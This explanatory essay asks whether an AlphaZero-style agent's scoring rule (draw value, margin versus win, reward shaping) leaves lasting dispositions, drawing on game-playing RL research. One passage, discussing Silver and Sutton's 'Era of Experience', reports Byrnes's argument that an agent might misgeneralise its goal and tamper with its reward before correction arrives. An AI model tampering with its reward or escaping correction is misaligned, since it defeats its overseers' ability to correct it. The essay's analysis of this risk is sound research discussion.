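# Does a game-playing AI's training objective leave a lasting disposition that shapes what it learns?

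## Learning a game from its result alone

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without studying any human games. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, introduced it in late 2017. AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. AlphaZero receives its reward at the end of each game, based only on the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.

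Someone has to decide how to turn results into numbers, even for a program that learns only from results and is often called a blank slate. A trainer could, for example, reward the margin of victory in points, or make a draw worth more than the midpoint between winning and losing. Each such choice is a score setting. It determines the agent's training objective, which is the quantity that training pushes the agent to increase, here the expected reward. The question is whether the choice leaves the agent with a lasting disposition, meaning a stable tendency to favour some kinds of outcome or play over others, beyond what differences in knowledge explain. Knowledge means whatever the agent has learned that can be true or false of the game, such as that a certain endgame is lost for Black.

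### The training loop

AlphaZero is built around one neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions of adjustable parameters, written θ. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function that takes a board position and returns a policy p, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value estimate v, a single number that predicts the reward at the end of the game. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so if the agent goes on to win half its games from some position, draw three in ten and lose the rest, the right value estimate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

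The parameters start out random, so the first games are aimless. Training then repeats one cycle:

1. The agent plays a game against itself, which is called self-play. Before each move it runs a tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies. In training each search consists of 800 simulated lines of play.
2. The search counts how often it tried each move and converts the counts into probabilities, π. The agent draws its actual move from π, so it usually plays the move that the search tried most, but not always.
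3. When the game ends, the program scores the final position and obtains the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. Every position from the game now has two targets attached to it, π for the policy and z for the value estimate. The program adjusts θ a little to bring the network's outputs closer to both. The updated network plays the next games.

The search does more than its place in step 1 suggests. At each point in a simulated line it picks the move with the highest sum Q + U, in the notation of Weiner, Montañez and colleagues, in *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*. Q is the average value of the positions that the search has already reached through that move. U is a bonus for exploring:

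U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P is the policy's probability for move a in position s, N(s, a) counts the visits to that move so far, the sum runs over all moves b in the position, and c is a constant. The search tries moves that the policy rates highly early on. As visits to a move accumulate, its bonus shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q. The search therefore tends to return better moves than the policy alone would, and the policy then learns to copy the search.

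For the adjustment in step 4, Silver and colleagues minimise this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

(This c is a different constant from the one in the search.) The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network predicted 0.6 for a position and the game ended in a loss, the error would be (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. For a draw it would be 0.36, and for a win 0.16. Over many games, predicting the average result minimizes the squared error, so v settles towards the expected reward.

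The middle term is a cross-entropy, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the search's. If 70 per cent of the search's visits went to one move, that move adds about 1.6 to the loss when the policy gives it a probability of 10 per cent, but only 0.25 when the policy gives it 70 per cent. The last term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the latest batch of games.

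This formula uses the result z only as something for the network to predict, and no term directly rewards winning. Reward affects the agent's moves indirectly. The result shapes the value estimates, which guide the search, and the policy learns to imitate the search. The search also scores any simulated line that reaches the end of the game, so some reward enters there directly. If a score setting leaves a trace in the finished agent, the value estimate is the first place to look for it.

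Go is the clearest example of how much a result can leave out. Players count points at the end, mostly for territory, and White receives a fixed number of extra points, the komi, to offset Black's advantage of moving first. Komi is typically 6.5 or 7.5, and the half point rules out ties. When only the result is rewarded, a win by half a point earns +1, the same as a win by fifty. Agents trained this way are known for slack moves, which keep the win but give up points or delay the end. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played only Go, estimated a probability of winning. Because chess and shogi have draws, Silver and colleagues had to change the score setting for AlphaZero, which estimates an expected outcome instead.

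For chess, the loop ran for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for self-play and 64 newer ones to train the network. After about four hours, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In a longer test of 1,000 games at three hours per game, it won 155 and lost six, according to *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's account of the full evaluation.

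### What the designers supplied

The claim that AlphaZero started from nothing is easiest to assess by comparing it with the Stockfish of the time. Stockfish judged a position by adding up features that people had designed and weighted, partly by hand, such as the value of each piece, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. It could also use a book of openings and endgame tablebases, which give the best move, found by exhaustive calculation, in any position with six pieces or fewer and in some with seven. AlphaZero uses none of this and did not train on human games.

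Silver and colleagues also list the game knowledge they built in. The network's inputs and outputs have the grid structure of the board. The search uses the complete rules to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. The inputs also mark facts that matter under the rules, such as castling rights and repeated positions. The typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random noise in the search. Chess and shogi games that run past a maximum length count as draws.

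Their list does not include the tree search itself, or the many settings that govern learning, most of which came from AlphaGo Zero, where the team had tuned the search settings automatically on Go. They changed only the noise setting from game to game, and Weiner and colleagues examined it as a possible way for human judgement to enter. At the start of each search, AlphaZero mixes the policy with random numbers, three parts policy to one part noise. A setting called α controls whether the noise is spread evenly over the moves or concentrated on a few. DeepMind lowered α as the number of moves in an average position rose, using 0.3 for chess (roughly 35 moves), 0.15 for shogi (80) and 0.03 for Go (250).

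Weiner and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small AlphaZero agents on Connect 4 with ten values of α, ten networks for each, and playing them against one another. The best value won about 45 per cent of its games, against 32 per cent for a value that made the noise almost uniform. They caution that establishing statistical significance would take more tests. Their agents also explored only 40 positions per move. Even if the result is taken at face value, α is only a modest hint, because a program could work it out by counting legal moves, with no understanding of chess.

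The designers choose part of the reward. The rules of chess name only three results, although Silver and colleagues write that the rules of the game score the final position. The designers set the value of a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss, and they set the cut-off for long games. An agent that shuffles its pieces in a winning position until the cut-off gets 0 instead of +1, so the cut-off slightly rewards finishing in time as well as winning. In Go, a game that reaches the limit is scored by counting points, so an agent that is ahead loses nothing by delaying.

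### Marcus's objection

The best-known attack on the blank-slate label came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The letters stand for innate algorithms, innate formats of representation, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a as close to zero as possible. Marcus argues that AlphaZero and its predecessors are nowhere near that. DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search rather than leaving an agent to discover it by playing. They gave the network convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detectors all over the board and so build in the assumption that a shape means much the same wherever it appears. They also supplied the board and the rules.

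Marcus compares AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which started with the screen pixels, the score and the joystick moves, but no rules or tree search. He supposes that the Atari system could not have learned Go to a high standard, and infers that AlphaGo's extra built-in structure explains part of its success. His supposition is plausible, but it is a guess. He suspects that DeepMind tried the experiment and did not publish the failure, but he has no result to cite.

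A defender of AlphaZero can accept most of this and still argue that the program learned strategy for itself. Silver and colleagues said that it had no knowledge of the games beyond their rules, and they listed the exceptions. They built in general machinery for learning board games. Tree search does not include the fact that a queen is worth more than a knight, so the program had to learn that. It also discovered, and often played, all twelve of the chess openings most popular with human players. The same algorithm learned three games with almost the same settings.

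One of Marcus's examples has weakened too. AlphaGo Zero exploited the symmetry of the Go board by rotating and reflecting positions, which he counts as human knowledge of Go. AlphaZero didn't use this trick for Go or chess, and still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The programs differed in other ways, so the trick may still have been useful, but a strong player could do without it. *Quem é David Silver*, a newspaper profile in Folha de Pernambuco, reports that Silver's systems later beat the best chess, shogi and Go programs without knowing the rules beforehand. The system that did this, MuZero, learned its own model of the game to search with. It still used tree search, however, which was Marcus's main example. He is right about the phrase if it is taken literally, though its defender is right about where the program's skill at chess came from.

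Marcus's formula has no term for reward, and that omission is more relevant to the present question than the terms it includes. His example of the minimal algorithm that even a blank slate would need is an operation that adjusts weights in response to reinforcement signals, so even the emptiest learner he describes receives a reward. For the Atari system, his closest example of a real blank slate, the reward was the score. Reward could be counted as part of a, since the algorithm responds to it, or of e, since it arrives with experience. Either way, someone other than the learner chose it, and people can debate built-in machinery without ever asking how that choice affects the learner.

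### What "lasting" could mean

That gap has mattered more since 2025. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose training general-purpose agents mainly on their own experience, with AlphaZero as one precedent, and taking rewards from measurable signals such as exam results or a user's heart rate. A second neural network would combine the signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct the combination over time. This scheme needs the agent's tendencies to change with each correction. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, thinks it would fail. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that an agent of this type judges its plans by a learned value function, which only approximates the reward and can differ from it in unfamiliar situations. Competently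 pursuing the wrong goal in new situations is called goal misgeneralisation. Later rewards would correct the value function, but only after the agent had carried out its plan, which is too late if the plan was to tamper with the reward. He also objects that switching flexibly among reward functions doesn't help if every available one invites dangerous behaviour. He argues from how the algorithms work and from an analogy with people, many of whom avoid an addictive drug that their brains would find rewarding; he reports no experiment of his own. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is committed to reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In June it chose Google Cloud's hardware to build what Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes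 as reinforcement learning "superlearners". Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Games are useful for studying this question because the reward is exact and an experimenter can change it at will. But a recognisable style of play is not enough to show that the training objective left a lasting disposition. In DeepMind's account, the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler remarks that AlphaZero imposes its style on a very wide range of positions. The company adds that AlphaZero seems to value material less than chess players usually do, giving up pieces early for a long-term return. This style could reflect a disposition, but it could just as well reflect knowledge, because a player who cares only about winning should make those sacrifices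 if they are sound. With only one score setting, there is no other style to compare it with.

"Lasting" also needs pinning down, since it covers at least three claims that call for different evidence.

**The tendency remains when reward stops.** During a match, nobody rewards AlphaZero or updates its network, but its value estimates still rank positions on a scale with the draw in the middle. This follows from the design. To show a disposition, an experimenter would train agents that differ only in the score setting, freeze them, and find positions where they agree about the likely results of each move but regularly choose different moves. Each setting needs several training runs, because even two runs under the same setting will differ somewhat. Search can also confound the comparison, because it maximises a play-time objective that can differ from the training objective, and it scores finished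 games by whatever rule the programmer supplies. The experimenter therefore has to give all the agents the same play-time objective or switch off the search and read their moves straight from the policy.

**The tendency survives training on a new objective.** The test trains an agent under one score setting, then under another, and compares it with agents that had the new setting from the start. Some of these are matched for total training and some for time under the new setting. Any gap has to persist after both groups have stopped changing, because a gap that keeps shrinking with training shows only that the agent is slow to adjust. Marcus suggested in 2018 that a system like AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch in order to play to lose, but he didn't test this. His suggestion could mean that old training would interfere with the new goal, or just that it would be no use for it.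 Only interference would count as a lasting disposition.

**The tendency affects what the agent learns next.** In self-play, an agent's own choices decide which positions it learns from, so an old preference could affect what the agent knows even after the preference itself is gone. Evidence for this has to come from testing what agents know. After training agents with different histories under the same new objective, the experimenter could test them on endgames for which tablebases give the true result, and look for whole classes of position that one group misjudges and the other gets right. The groups would need to be matched for their knowledge of those endgames when the objective changed, because otherwise one group might have known less from the start. To find out whether the choice of games caused the difference, the experimenter could then train both groups on an identical set of games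 instead of their own. If the difference disappears, it came from the positions that each group had steered towards.

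## What the scoring rule makes an agent prefer

Two score settings can use different numbers and still favour the same moves. Agents trained under two such settings are trained for the same goal, so any difference in their play must have another cause.

### Changes that leave the best play alone

An agent that maximises expected reward ranks moves by their average reward. If the trainer replaces every final reward R with aR + b, where a is positive, every average changes in the same way:

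E[aR + b] = a·E[R] + b

Multiplying every final score by a positive number and adding a constant b doesn't change how an agent ranks its options. Scoring chess as tournaments do, with 1, ½ and 0, favours the same play as AlphaZero's +1, 0 and −1. In a game with only two results, all scores that put a win above a loss are equivalent. With three results, the trainer can rescale any such scores so that a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, which leaves only the value of a draw to choose. The constant b must be added only once, at the end of the game. An agent that received it on every move would have a reason to prolong the game if b were positive, or to shorten it if b were negative.

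The scale of the rewards does affect AlphaZero's search, however. The search chooses moves by the sum Q + U, and Q grows with the rewards while the exploration bonus U does not. Suppose move A has Q = 0.20 and a bonus of 0.05, and move B has Q = 0.10 and a bonus of 0.20. The search tries B next, because B's total is 0.30 and A's is 0.25. If the trainer multiplies all rewards by ten, A's total becomes 2.05 and B's becomes 1.20, so the search returns to A and explores less. Multiplying the constant in U by ten would restore the original ratio of Q to U. The larger rewards also change the training loss, because the squared error of the value estimate becomes a hundred times larger while the policy's term stays the same size.

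An agent might also look indifferent to points only because its search failed to tell the moves apart. In *Leela Zero Score* (2022), Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues trained a Go agent on the points margin, which they divided by 81, the number of intersections on their small board, to fit the range of the existing search code. One extra point therefore adds only about 0.012 to Q, and an exploration bonus tuned for wins and losses could easily outweigh that difference.

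Trainers often add rewards during the game to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of it that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The trainer assigns each position s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward for every step from s to the next position s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

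Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. AlphaZero doesn't discount, so γ = 1. Over a whole game, each intermediate potential is then added once and subtracted once, which leaves only Φ(end) − Φ(start). If finished games have a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(start), whatever moves the players chose.

In chess, the potential could be a tenth of the material lead, counted in pawns. An agent that captures a knight, worth about three pawns, gains 0.3 immediately and gives it back by the end of the game. The bonus provides early feedback without changing which moves are best. If the agent could keep the 0.3, it might choose a worse move. For example, if a quiet move had an expected result of 0.9 and capturing the knight only 0.7, the bonus would raise the capture's value to 1.0, and the agent would take the knight. Ng, Harada and Russell also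 proved that potential-based bonuses are the only ones of this type that preserve the best strategy in every environment.

Their theorem shows that comparing raw value estimates can be misleading. An agent with perfect estimates under shaping would value each position at V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is the value without shaping. Its estimates would differ from an unshaped agent's in almost every position, but both agents would rank the moves identically. The theorem applies only to the best policy, so the two agents could still play quite differently halfway through training.

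The bluffing card game Coup provides an example of shaping without this guarantee. *CoupVisor* (2026) compares a reward for coins gained and players eliminated with one for winning the game. A player can collect plenty of coins and still lose, so the two rewards can favour different play. The paper's central finding is that the reward definition, rather than the learning algorithm, decided which learned policy won. But the two versions also differed in which recorded moves they rewarded the agent for matching. In the environment the paper describes, the shaped version rewarded matching any player's move, while the other rewarded matching only the moves of eventual winners.

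### What a draw is worth

Consider an agent choosing between a safe move and a sharp one. Both score settings below use the same chances:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value under +1/0/−1 | Value under 3/1/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 | 1.05 |
| Sharp | 40% | 10% | 50% | −0.10 | 1.30 |

Under AlphaZero's setting, the sharp move is worth 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, so the agent plays safe. Under the 3/1/0 scoring that football leagues use, the sharp move is worth 3 × 0.40 + 0.10 = 1.30, and the agent chooses it instead. On a scale where a win is +1 and a loss is −1, football scoring puts a draw at −⅓, well below the point where the agent's choice changes. If a draw is worth d, the safe move is worth 0.9d and the sharp move is worth −0.10 + 0.1d, so the sharp move is better whenever d is below −0.125.

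Two agents could agree on every percentage in the table and still choose differently, which would be a difference in disposition alone.

The exact numbers matter only when the agent has to weigh uncertain outcomes, as it does in the example. If it knew that one move drew and another lost, it would choose the draw under any setting that ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) presents a version of AlphaZero that needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes, and reports that it learned optimal play on a sample game in about the same time as the original. This removes the need to pick numbers by hand, but a ranking alone doesn't settle whether to play the safe move or the sharp one. An agent choosing between them needs a further rule, supplied by either a person or the algorithm.

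The football setting also breaks an assumption in AlphaZero's search, which calculates one player's value for a position and flips the sign to get the opponent's. This is valid in a zero-sum game, where the two rewards always add up to zero. The encyclopedia article *Zero-sum game* treats such games as a special case of constant-sum games, and with any constant total, the opponent's value can be calculated from the player's own. For instance, the search described in *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) uses a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the opponent's value to be 1 minus the player's own.

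Under 3/1/0, the players' points total three if somebody wins and two if they draw, so subtracting one player's value from a fixed total doesn't give the other's. A player who wins half the time and loses half the time has a value of 1.5, and so does the opponent. A player who wins a quarter of the time and otherwise draws also has a value of 1.5, but the opponent has only 0.75. The search would have to track both players' values, or the separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The scoring also gives both players an interest in avoiding draws when the position is level. An even chance of winning or losing is worth 1.5 points to each of them and a draw only 1, so self-play could push both sides towards riskier play.

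A trainer who wants to keep the simple search can penalise one side for a draw and credit the other. Suppose White gets −0.2 and Black gets +0.2. Of the two moves in the table, White now plays the sharp one (−0.12 against −0.18), while Black plays the safe one (0.18 against −0.08). The rewards still add up to zero, but an agent that plays both colours learns to avoid draws as White and favour them as Black, so the trainer can't use this method to produce a general dislike of draws.

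### Winning by more, or winning more often

In a game with points, the trainer can reward the margin instead of the win. Suppose that the final margin after each move follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the agent has a steady option and a wild one:

| Situation | Move | Average margin | Spread (standard deviation) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Steady | −5 | 5 | 16% |
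| Behind | Wild | −7 | 14 | 31% |
| Ahead | Steady | +5 | 5 | 84% |
| Ahead | Wild | +7 | 14 | 69% |

An agent rewarded for its margin chooses whatever gives the highest average margin. It plays steadily when behind and takes risks when ahead. An agent rewarded only for winning does the opposite, and each time this lowers its average margin by two points but raises its chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

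This happens because the chance of winning depends on the average divided by the spread. A wider spread brings that ratio closer to zero and the chance closer to 50 per cent, which helps the player who is behind and hurts the leader. The ratio also shows how much variance is worth. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, asks how much of its average score a sports team should sacrifice to increase its variance. In the table, the trailing player could accept any average above −14 at the wider spread and still win more often than with the steady move, a sacrifice of up to nine points.

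Sometimes an agent can change the variance of its score without changing the average. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) compares ten two-point shots with ten three-point shots. If the two-point shots succeed 60 per cent of the time and the three-point shots 40 per cent, both plans average 12 points, but their variances are 9.6 and 21.6. The paper recommends the two-point shots for a team that is likely to win. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust analysed a coin game in which every flip is worth zero on average, so a player who cared only about the average score would have no reason to prefer any strategy. The best strategy for winning is to gamble heavily when behind and to stop flipping once the score reaches 6. A player who follows it tends to win narrowly or lose badly, and might seem careless to someone who saw only the final scores.

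Go programmers faced the same conflict long before AlphaZero. Chen (2004) observed that a program that judges positions by territory will easily make the mistake of invading when it is already comfortably ahead, and proposed estimating the chance of winning instead. Morandin and colleagues explain that if an AlphaGo Zero-style search averaged score differences, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

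Experiments with video games support this. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) compared several ways for a search to weigh its results. One method, with an added bias towards high scores, often got its character killed. It ranked above ordinary tree search when only won games were compared, but did significantly worse overall. Another method also won with higher scores, but won less often. These methods changed the search itself, so the results are not evidence of a disposition left by training.

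Go involves no chance, though, so it isn't obvious where the variance would come from. For a player who could calculate everything, the two rewards would hardly conflict, because a move that secures the largest possible margin also wins whenever a win is possible. Pasqualini and colleagues address this in a revised version of their paper, retitled *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*. Their theoretical result is that, in games with chance, an agent that plays optimally for the win treats uncertainty differently depending on whether it is winning or losing, and when losing it chooses actions that increase the variance of the score. To extend this to Go, they assume that an agent's approximation errors act like chance.

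The assumption reasonably describes the agent's own estimates. A value estimate of 0.3 is an average over positions that the network can't tell apart, some of which led to wins and some to losses. For the agent, choosing such a position is much like placing a bet. But the network may misjudge the same kind of position every time, so its errors aren't independent like rolls of dice. In self-play the opponent shares those misjudgements, so a losing agent may gain less from complicating the game than the analogy suggests. The uncertainty also shrinks as the agent improves. Two agents with the same win-only objective could therefore differ in how strongly they favour complicated positions just because one evaluates them more accurately.

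### Slack moves

A Go agent trained only to win may be sensibly trading points for a safer win when it gives up two points while ahead, like the leader in the table who accepts a smaller average margin. Other slack moves seem to gain nothing, and happen because the agent's value estimate is nearly the same for all near-certain wins.

Morandin and colleagues model the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the lead, which shows how flat the ends are:

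chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead))

The number β measures how settled the game is. With β = 0.5, a mistake that turns a one-point lead into a one-point deficit cuts the chance of winning from 62 to 38 per cent, while one that reduces a 20-point lead to 18 cuts it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The network's estimation errors are likely to be larger than that, so the value estimate can't separate the better move from the worse one. The curve is equally flat when the agent is far behind. *SAI* (2019), a follow-up paper, points out that AlphaGo-like programs play less than optimally when the chance of winning is very low as well as when it is very high. This limits the variance result in practice, because an agent that is far behind may be unable to tell which gambles are promising.

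When all the values are nearly equal, the search relies mainly on the exploration bonus. It then visits moves roughly in proportion to the policy's own probabilities, so the policy learns to copy itself. A habit picked up earlier in training would go almost uncorrected. The reward would not weaken it, but AlphaZero's random noise should do so slowly, because the noise favours no particular move on average.

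The board game Hex lets researchers study this without points. Two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two edges with a chain wins. There are no draws or margins of victory, so a winning player can be slack only by taking longer to win. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined AlphaZero agents that another researcher had trained on a 9×9 board. The reward depended only on the result, and the training loss had no term or discount to encourage faster wins.

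The researchers composed a position by hand in which Black could end the game immediately or play a different move and win on the next turn. They ran the search 100 times, and in most runs it gave the slower move the higher probability. In another position, taken from the agent's self-play, Black already had a guaranteed win and six moves that brought it closer. They report that the agent valued every possible move above 0.99, although in their caption for the same position they say only that most values were above 0.98. When they continued the game from there 100 times, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49. In separate tests, even at the end of training, the agent wasted moves about a quarter of the time on cells that could no longer affect the result or that one player had effectively captured.

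Lovering and colleagues write that the agent is sometimes "either blind or agnostic to a winning move". They could test for blindness, meaning a lack of knowledge, because they had built positions in which the opponent was also about to win, so any delay lost the game. By the end of training, the agent could use all the tested winning patterns in these positions. When they removed the threat, so that delay no longer lost the game, it completed the patterns less often, even though it could use them.

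That is also evidence against a preference for delay. An agent that preferred longer games would give up some chance of winning to get them, but this agent stopped delaying when delay would have lost it the game. It may even have a slight incentive to win quickly, since the 51 continuations without a wasted move are hard to explain by random choice, unless the board was nearly full. An AlphaZero agent in training sometimes plays an inferior move by chance, so every extra turn carries a small risk. Its search also scores a finished win at exactly 1 but estimates an unfinished one at slightly less.

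But an agent can form habits even when its reward favours no particular move. In the hand-made position, the search leaned towards the slower move in most of its 100 runs. That move formed a bridge, a pattern of two cells that the opponent can't break with a single move, and bridges are useful through most of a game of Hex. The policy may have learned to rate bridges highly and kept doing so where they no longer mattered. If the tendency proved stable, it would count as a disposition, since the agent's knowledge of how to win doesn't explain it. The score setting would have allowed the habit without favouring it. Training several agents under the same setting would help to find the cause. If they leaned towards different moves, the cause would probably be chance differences in their training, but if they all leaned towards bridges, it would more likely be the game or the way such networks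 learn.

A trainer can leave no room for such habits by scoring the tied outcomes differently. SAI can adjust the komi in its own estimates so that a lopsided game counts as closer, and the Go program KataGo adds a bonus for points that levels off at large margins (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). In Hex, a discount of 1 per cent per turn would make a win two turns later worth about 2 per cent less. The discount would also affect choices between outcomes that were not tied. The agent would accept a slightly riskier win if it came sooner, and when losing it would prefer to lose as late as possible, because the discount also shrinks the penalty for a later defeat.

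## How the objective selects what is learned

A score setting can affect what an agent learns as well as what it prefers. In self-play, an agent's preferences affect which positions it learns from. The score also determines which differences between positions the network has to learn to distinguish, because learning a difference that never changes the reward doesn't improve its predictions.

### Positions the agent seldom reaches

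Suppose two chess agents each play 100,000 training games. One scores a draw halfway between a win and a loss, while the other scores it lower, which makes draws unattractive. One opening line usually ends in a draw. The first agent plays it in 60,000 games. The draw-averse agent plays it in only 2,000, mostly because training adds some randomness to its moves.

The average of n independent results has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. If σ is 1, the largest possible value on a scale from −1 to +1, the standard error is about 0.022 for the draw-averse agent and 0.004 for the midpoint agent. The draw-averse agent's error is between five and six times larger, but it is still small, equivalent to about one game in a hundred changing from a loss to a win. If 80 per cent of the games in the line are drawn and the rest are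 split evenly between wins and losses, σ is about 0.45 and both errors fall by more than half.

The difference matters more further into the line. If an endgame arises in one of every 500 games that enter the line, the midpoint agent sees it 120 times and the draw-averse agent four times. With a spread of 1, the standard errors of their estimates are about 0.09 and 0.5. An error of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, so the draw-averse agent learns very little from its four games. These figures are a rough guide, because a network also learns from similar positions in other lines.

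More games would reduce the sampling error, but the agent's value estimates would still describe what happens between players like itself. Suppose that in one position White can force a draw by repeating moves, while playing on wins 30 per cent of games, draws 20 per cent and loses 50 per cent. Under AlphaZero's scoring, playing on is worth −0.2 and the draw 0, so the agent repeats. Under football's 3/1/0 scoring, playing on is worth 1.10 points and the draw only 1, so the agent plays on.

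The first agent's games from this position all end in draws, while in the second agent's games White loses more often than it wins. Both records are accurate, but White can always force a draw, so it would be wrong to conclude from the second record that the position itself favors Black, however many games the record contained.

Self-play corrects some mistakes more readily than others. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes how an agent that overrates an action usually tries it and discovers the mistake, while an agent that underrates an action needs exploration to discover it. A draw-averse agent that wrongly rates a drawish line as lost therefore has little reason to return to it. A similar imbalance could arise in Go. An agent rewarded only for winning has reason to complicate the game when it is behind, so it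 would see more complicated losing positions than an agent rewarded for points.

Agents can specialise in this way even when their score settings are identical. ChessBase's *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) summarises earlier work in which researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain, with the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik, compared four training runs of AlphaZero. They looked at Black's reply in the Ruy Lopez (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5). After a million training steps, two networks gave 3…Nf6 a probability of about 90 per cent. The other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred 3…a6, which the article calls equally good. All four were versions of the same system, so chance differences early in training probably determined which move each run came to prefer. To show that a score setting steered agents towards certain openings, a study has to find a larger difference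 than this.

### Learning from another agent's games

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much it matters which agent generates the training data. In a setup they called tandem learning, they trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. The active agent played and learned in the usual way. The passive agent had the same design and learned from the same batches of data in the same order, but never chose any actions during training.

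The passive agents generally learned poorly from data that was good enough for the active ones. The agents estimate a value for each action and play the one with the highest estimate. The active and passive networks' estimates tended to be similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but less so for the alternatives. Across 57 games, the two networks' highest-valued actions differed on average in more than 75 per cent of the situations that the active agent met. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and these errors grew during training.

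In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original. The copy then kept learning from games the frozen original played. It therefore started out good at the game and learning from its own style of play. Its performance still fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

The results best fit the explanation that a network guesses badly about actions it rarely sees, and a passive agent can't correct those guesses because it never acts on them and sees the outcome. The gap between the agents shrank when the active one took more random actions, which put more alternatives into the data. Randomness in the environment made no substantial difference, since it repeated old actions instead of introducing new ones. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Giving it the active agent's learning targets closed only a small part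 of the gap. Letting it generate some of its own data helped much more. A share of 10 to 20 per cent reduced the gap substantially, and an equal mixture removed it.

Both agents in each pair had the same reward, so the experiment isolates the effect of generating the data and doesn't show what a different objective would do. But if two agents with the same goal can learn such different things from one stream of data, a score setting that changes the stream could plausibly have a large effect too. It is uncertain how well the result carries over to AlphaZero, because an Atari agent of this kind acts directly on its estimates, while AlphaZero's tree search can sometimes expose a bad estimate by looking a few moves ahead.

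The result complicates the test for a lasting disposition in which two groups of agents train on the same recorded games. If one group had played those games, the other would be learning passively and might do worse for that reason alone. Games from a third source would be fairer, but both groups might then play badly.

### Starting games from neglected positions

A trainer can also widen the range of positions directly. SAI is a Go program that uses an S-shaped curve to convert a lead into a chance of winning. Its network must estimate both the lead and the steepness of the curve for every position. A finished game shows only who won at one value of komi, and many combinations of lead and steepness fit that result. Lopsided positions are especially uninformative because they lie at the flat ends of the curve.

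In the 9×9 version that *SAI* describes, every position in a training game has a 2 per cent chance of starting an additional game, called a branch. The program resets the komi for the branch so that, by its current estimate, neither side is ahead. If Black leads by 20 points on the board, White receives about 20 points of komi, which makes an almost decided position competitive again. The team used two complete games for every branch and varied the komi in those games too. In their earlier work on a 7×7 board, they could not get accurate estimates of both numbers without branching. With branching, the best networks typically predicted the margin to within half a point at or near the end of the game.

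The same idea could help the draw-averse chess agent. If the trainer started 10,000 of its 100,000 games in the drawish line, the standard error at the start of the line would fall from 0.022 to about 0.009. But the agent would still play those games in its own way, so its estimates would still describe games between draw-averse players. Branching in SAI also changes the komi and therefore what counts as a win, so a player who was comfortably ahead now needs every point. The improvement in SAI's estimates could therefore come from the wider range of positions, the changed winning condition or both.

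### Which distinctions affect the reward

Even two agents that saw the same positions could learn different things about them. The clearest theory of this comes from research on agents that, like MuZero, learn their own model of the environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate such a model has to be. A model, in their sense, predicts the reward for an action and the state that follows it. An agent uses these predictions to update its estimate of a state's value:

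updated value of s = average of [r + γ · v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, v the current value function, and γ the discount factor. The average runs over the actions a given policy might take and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. The models can otherwise differ in what they predict will happen next.

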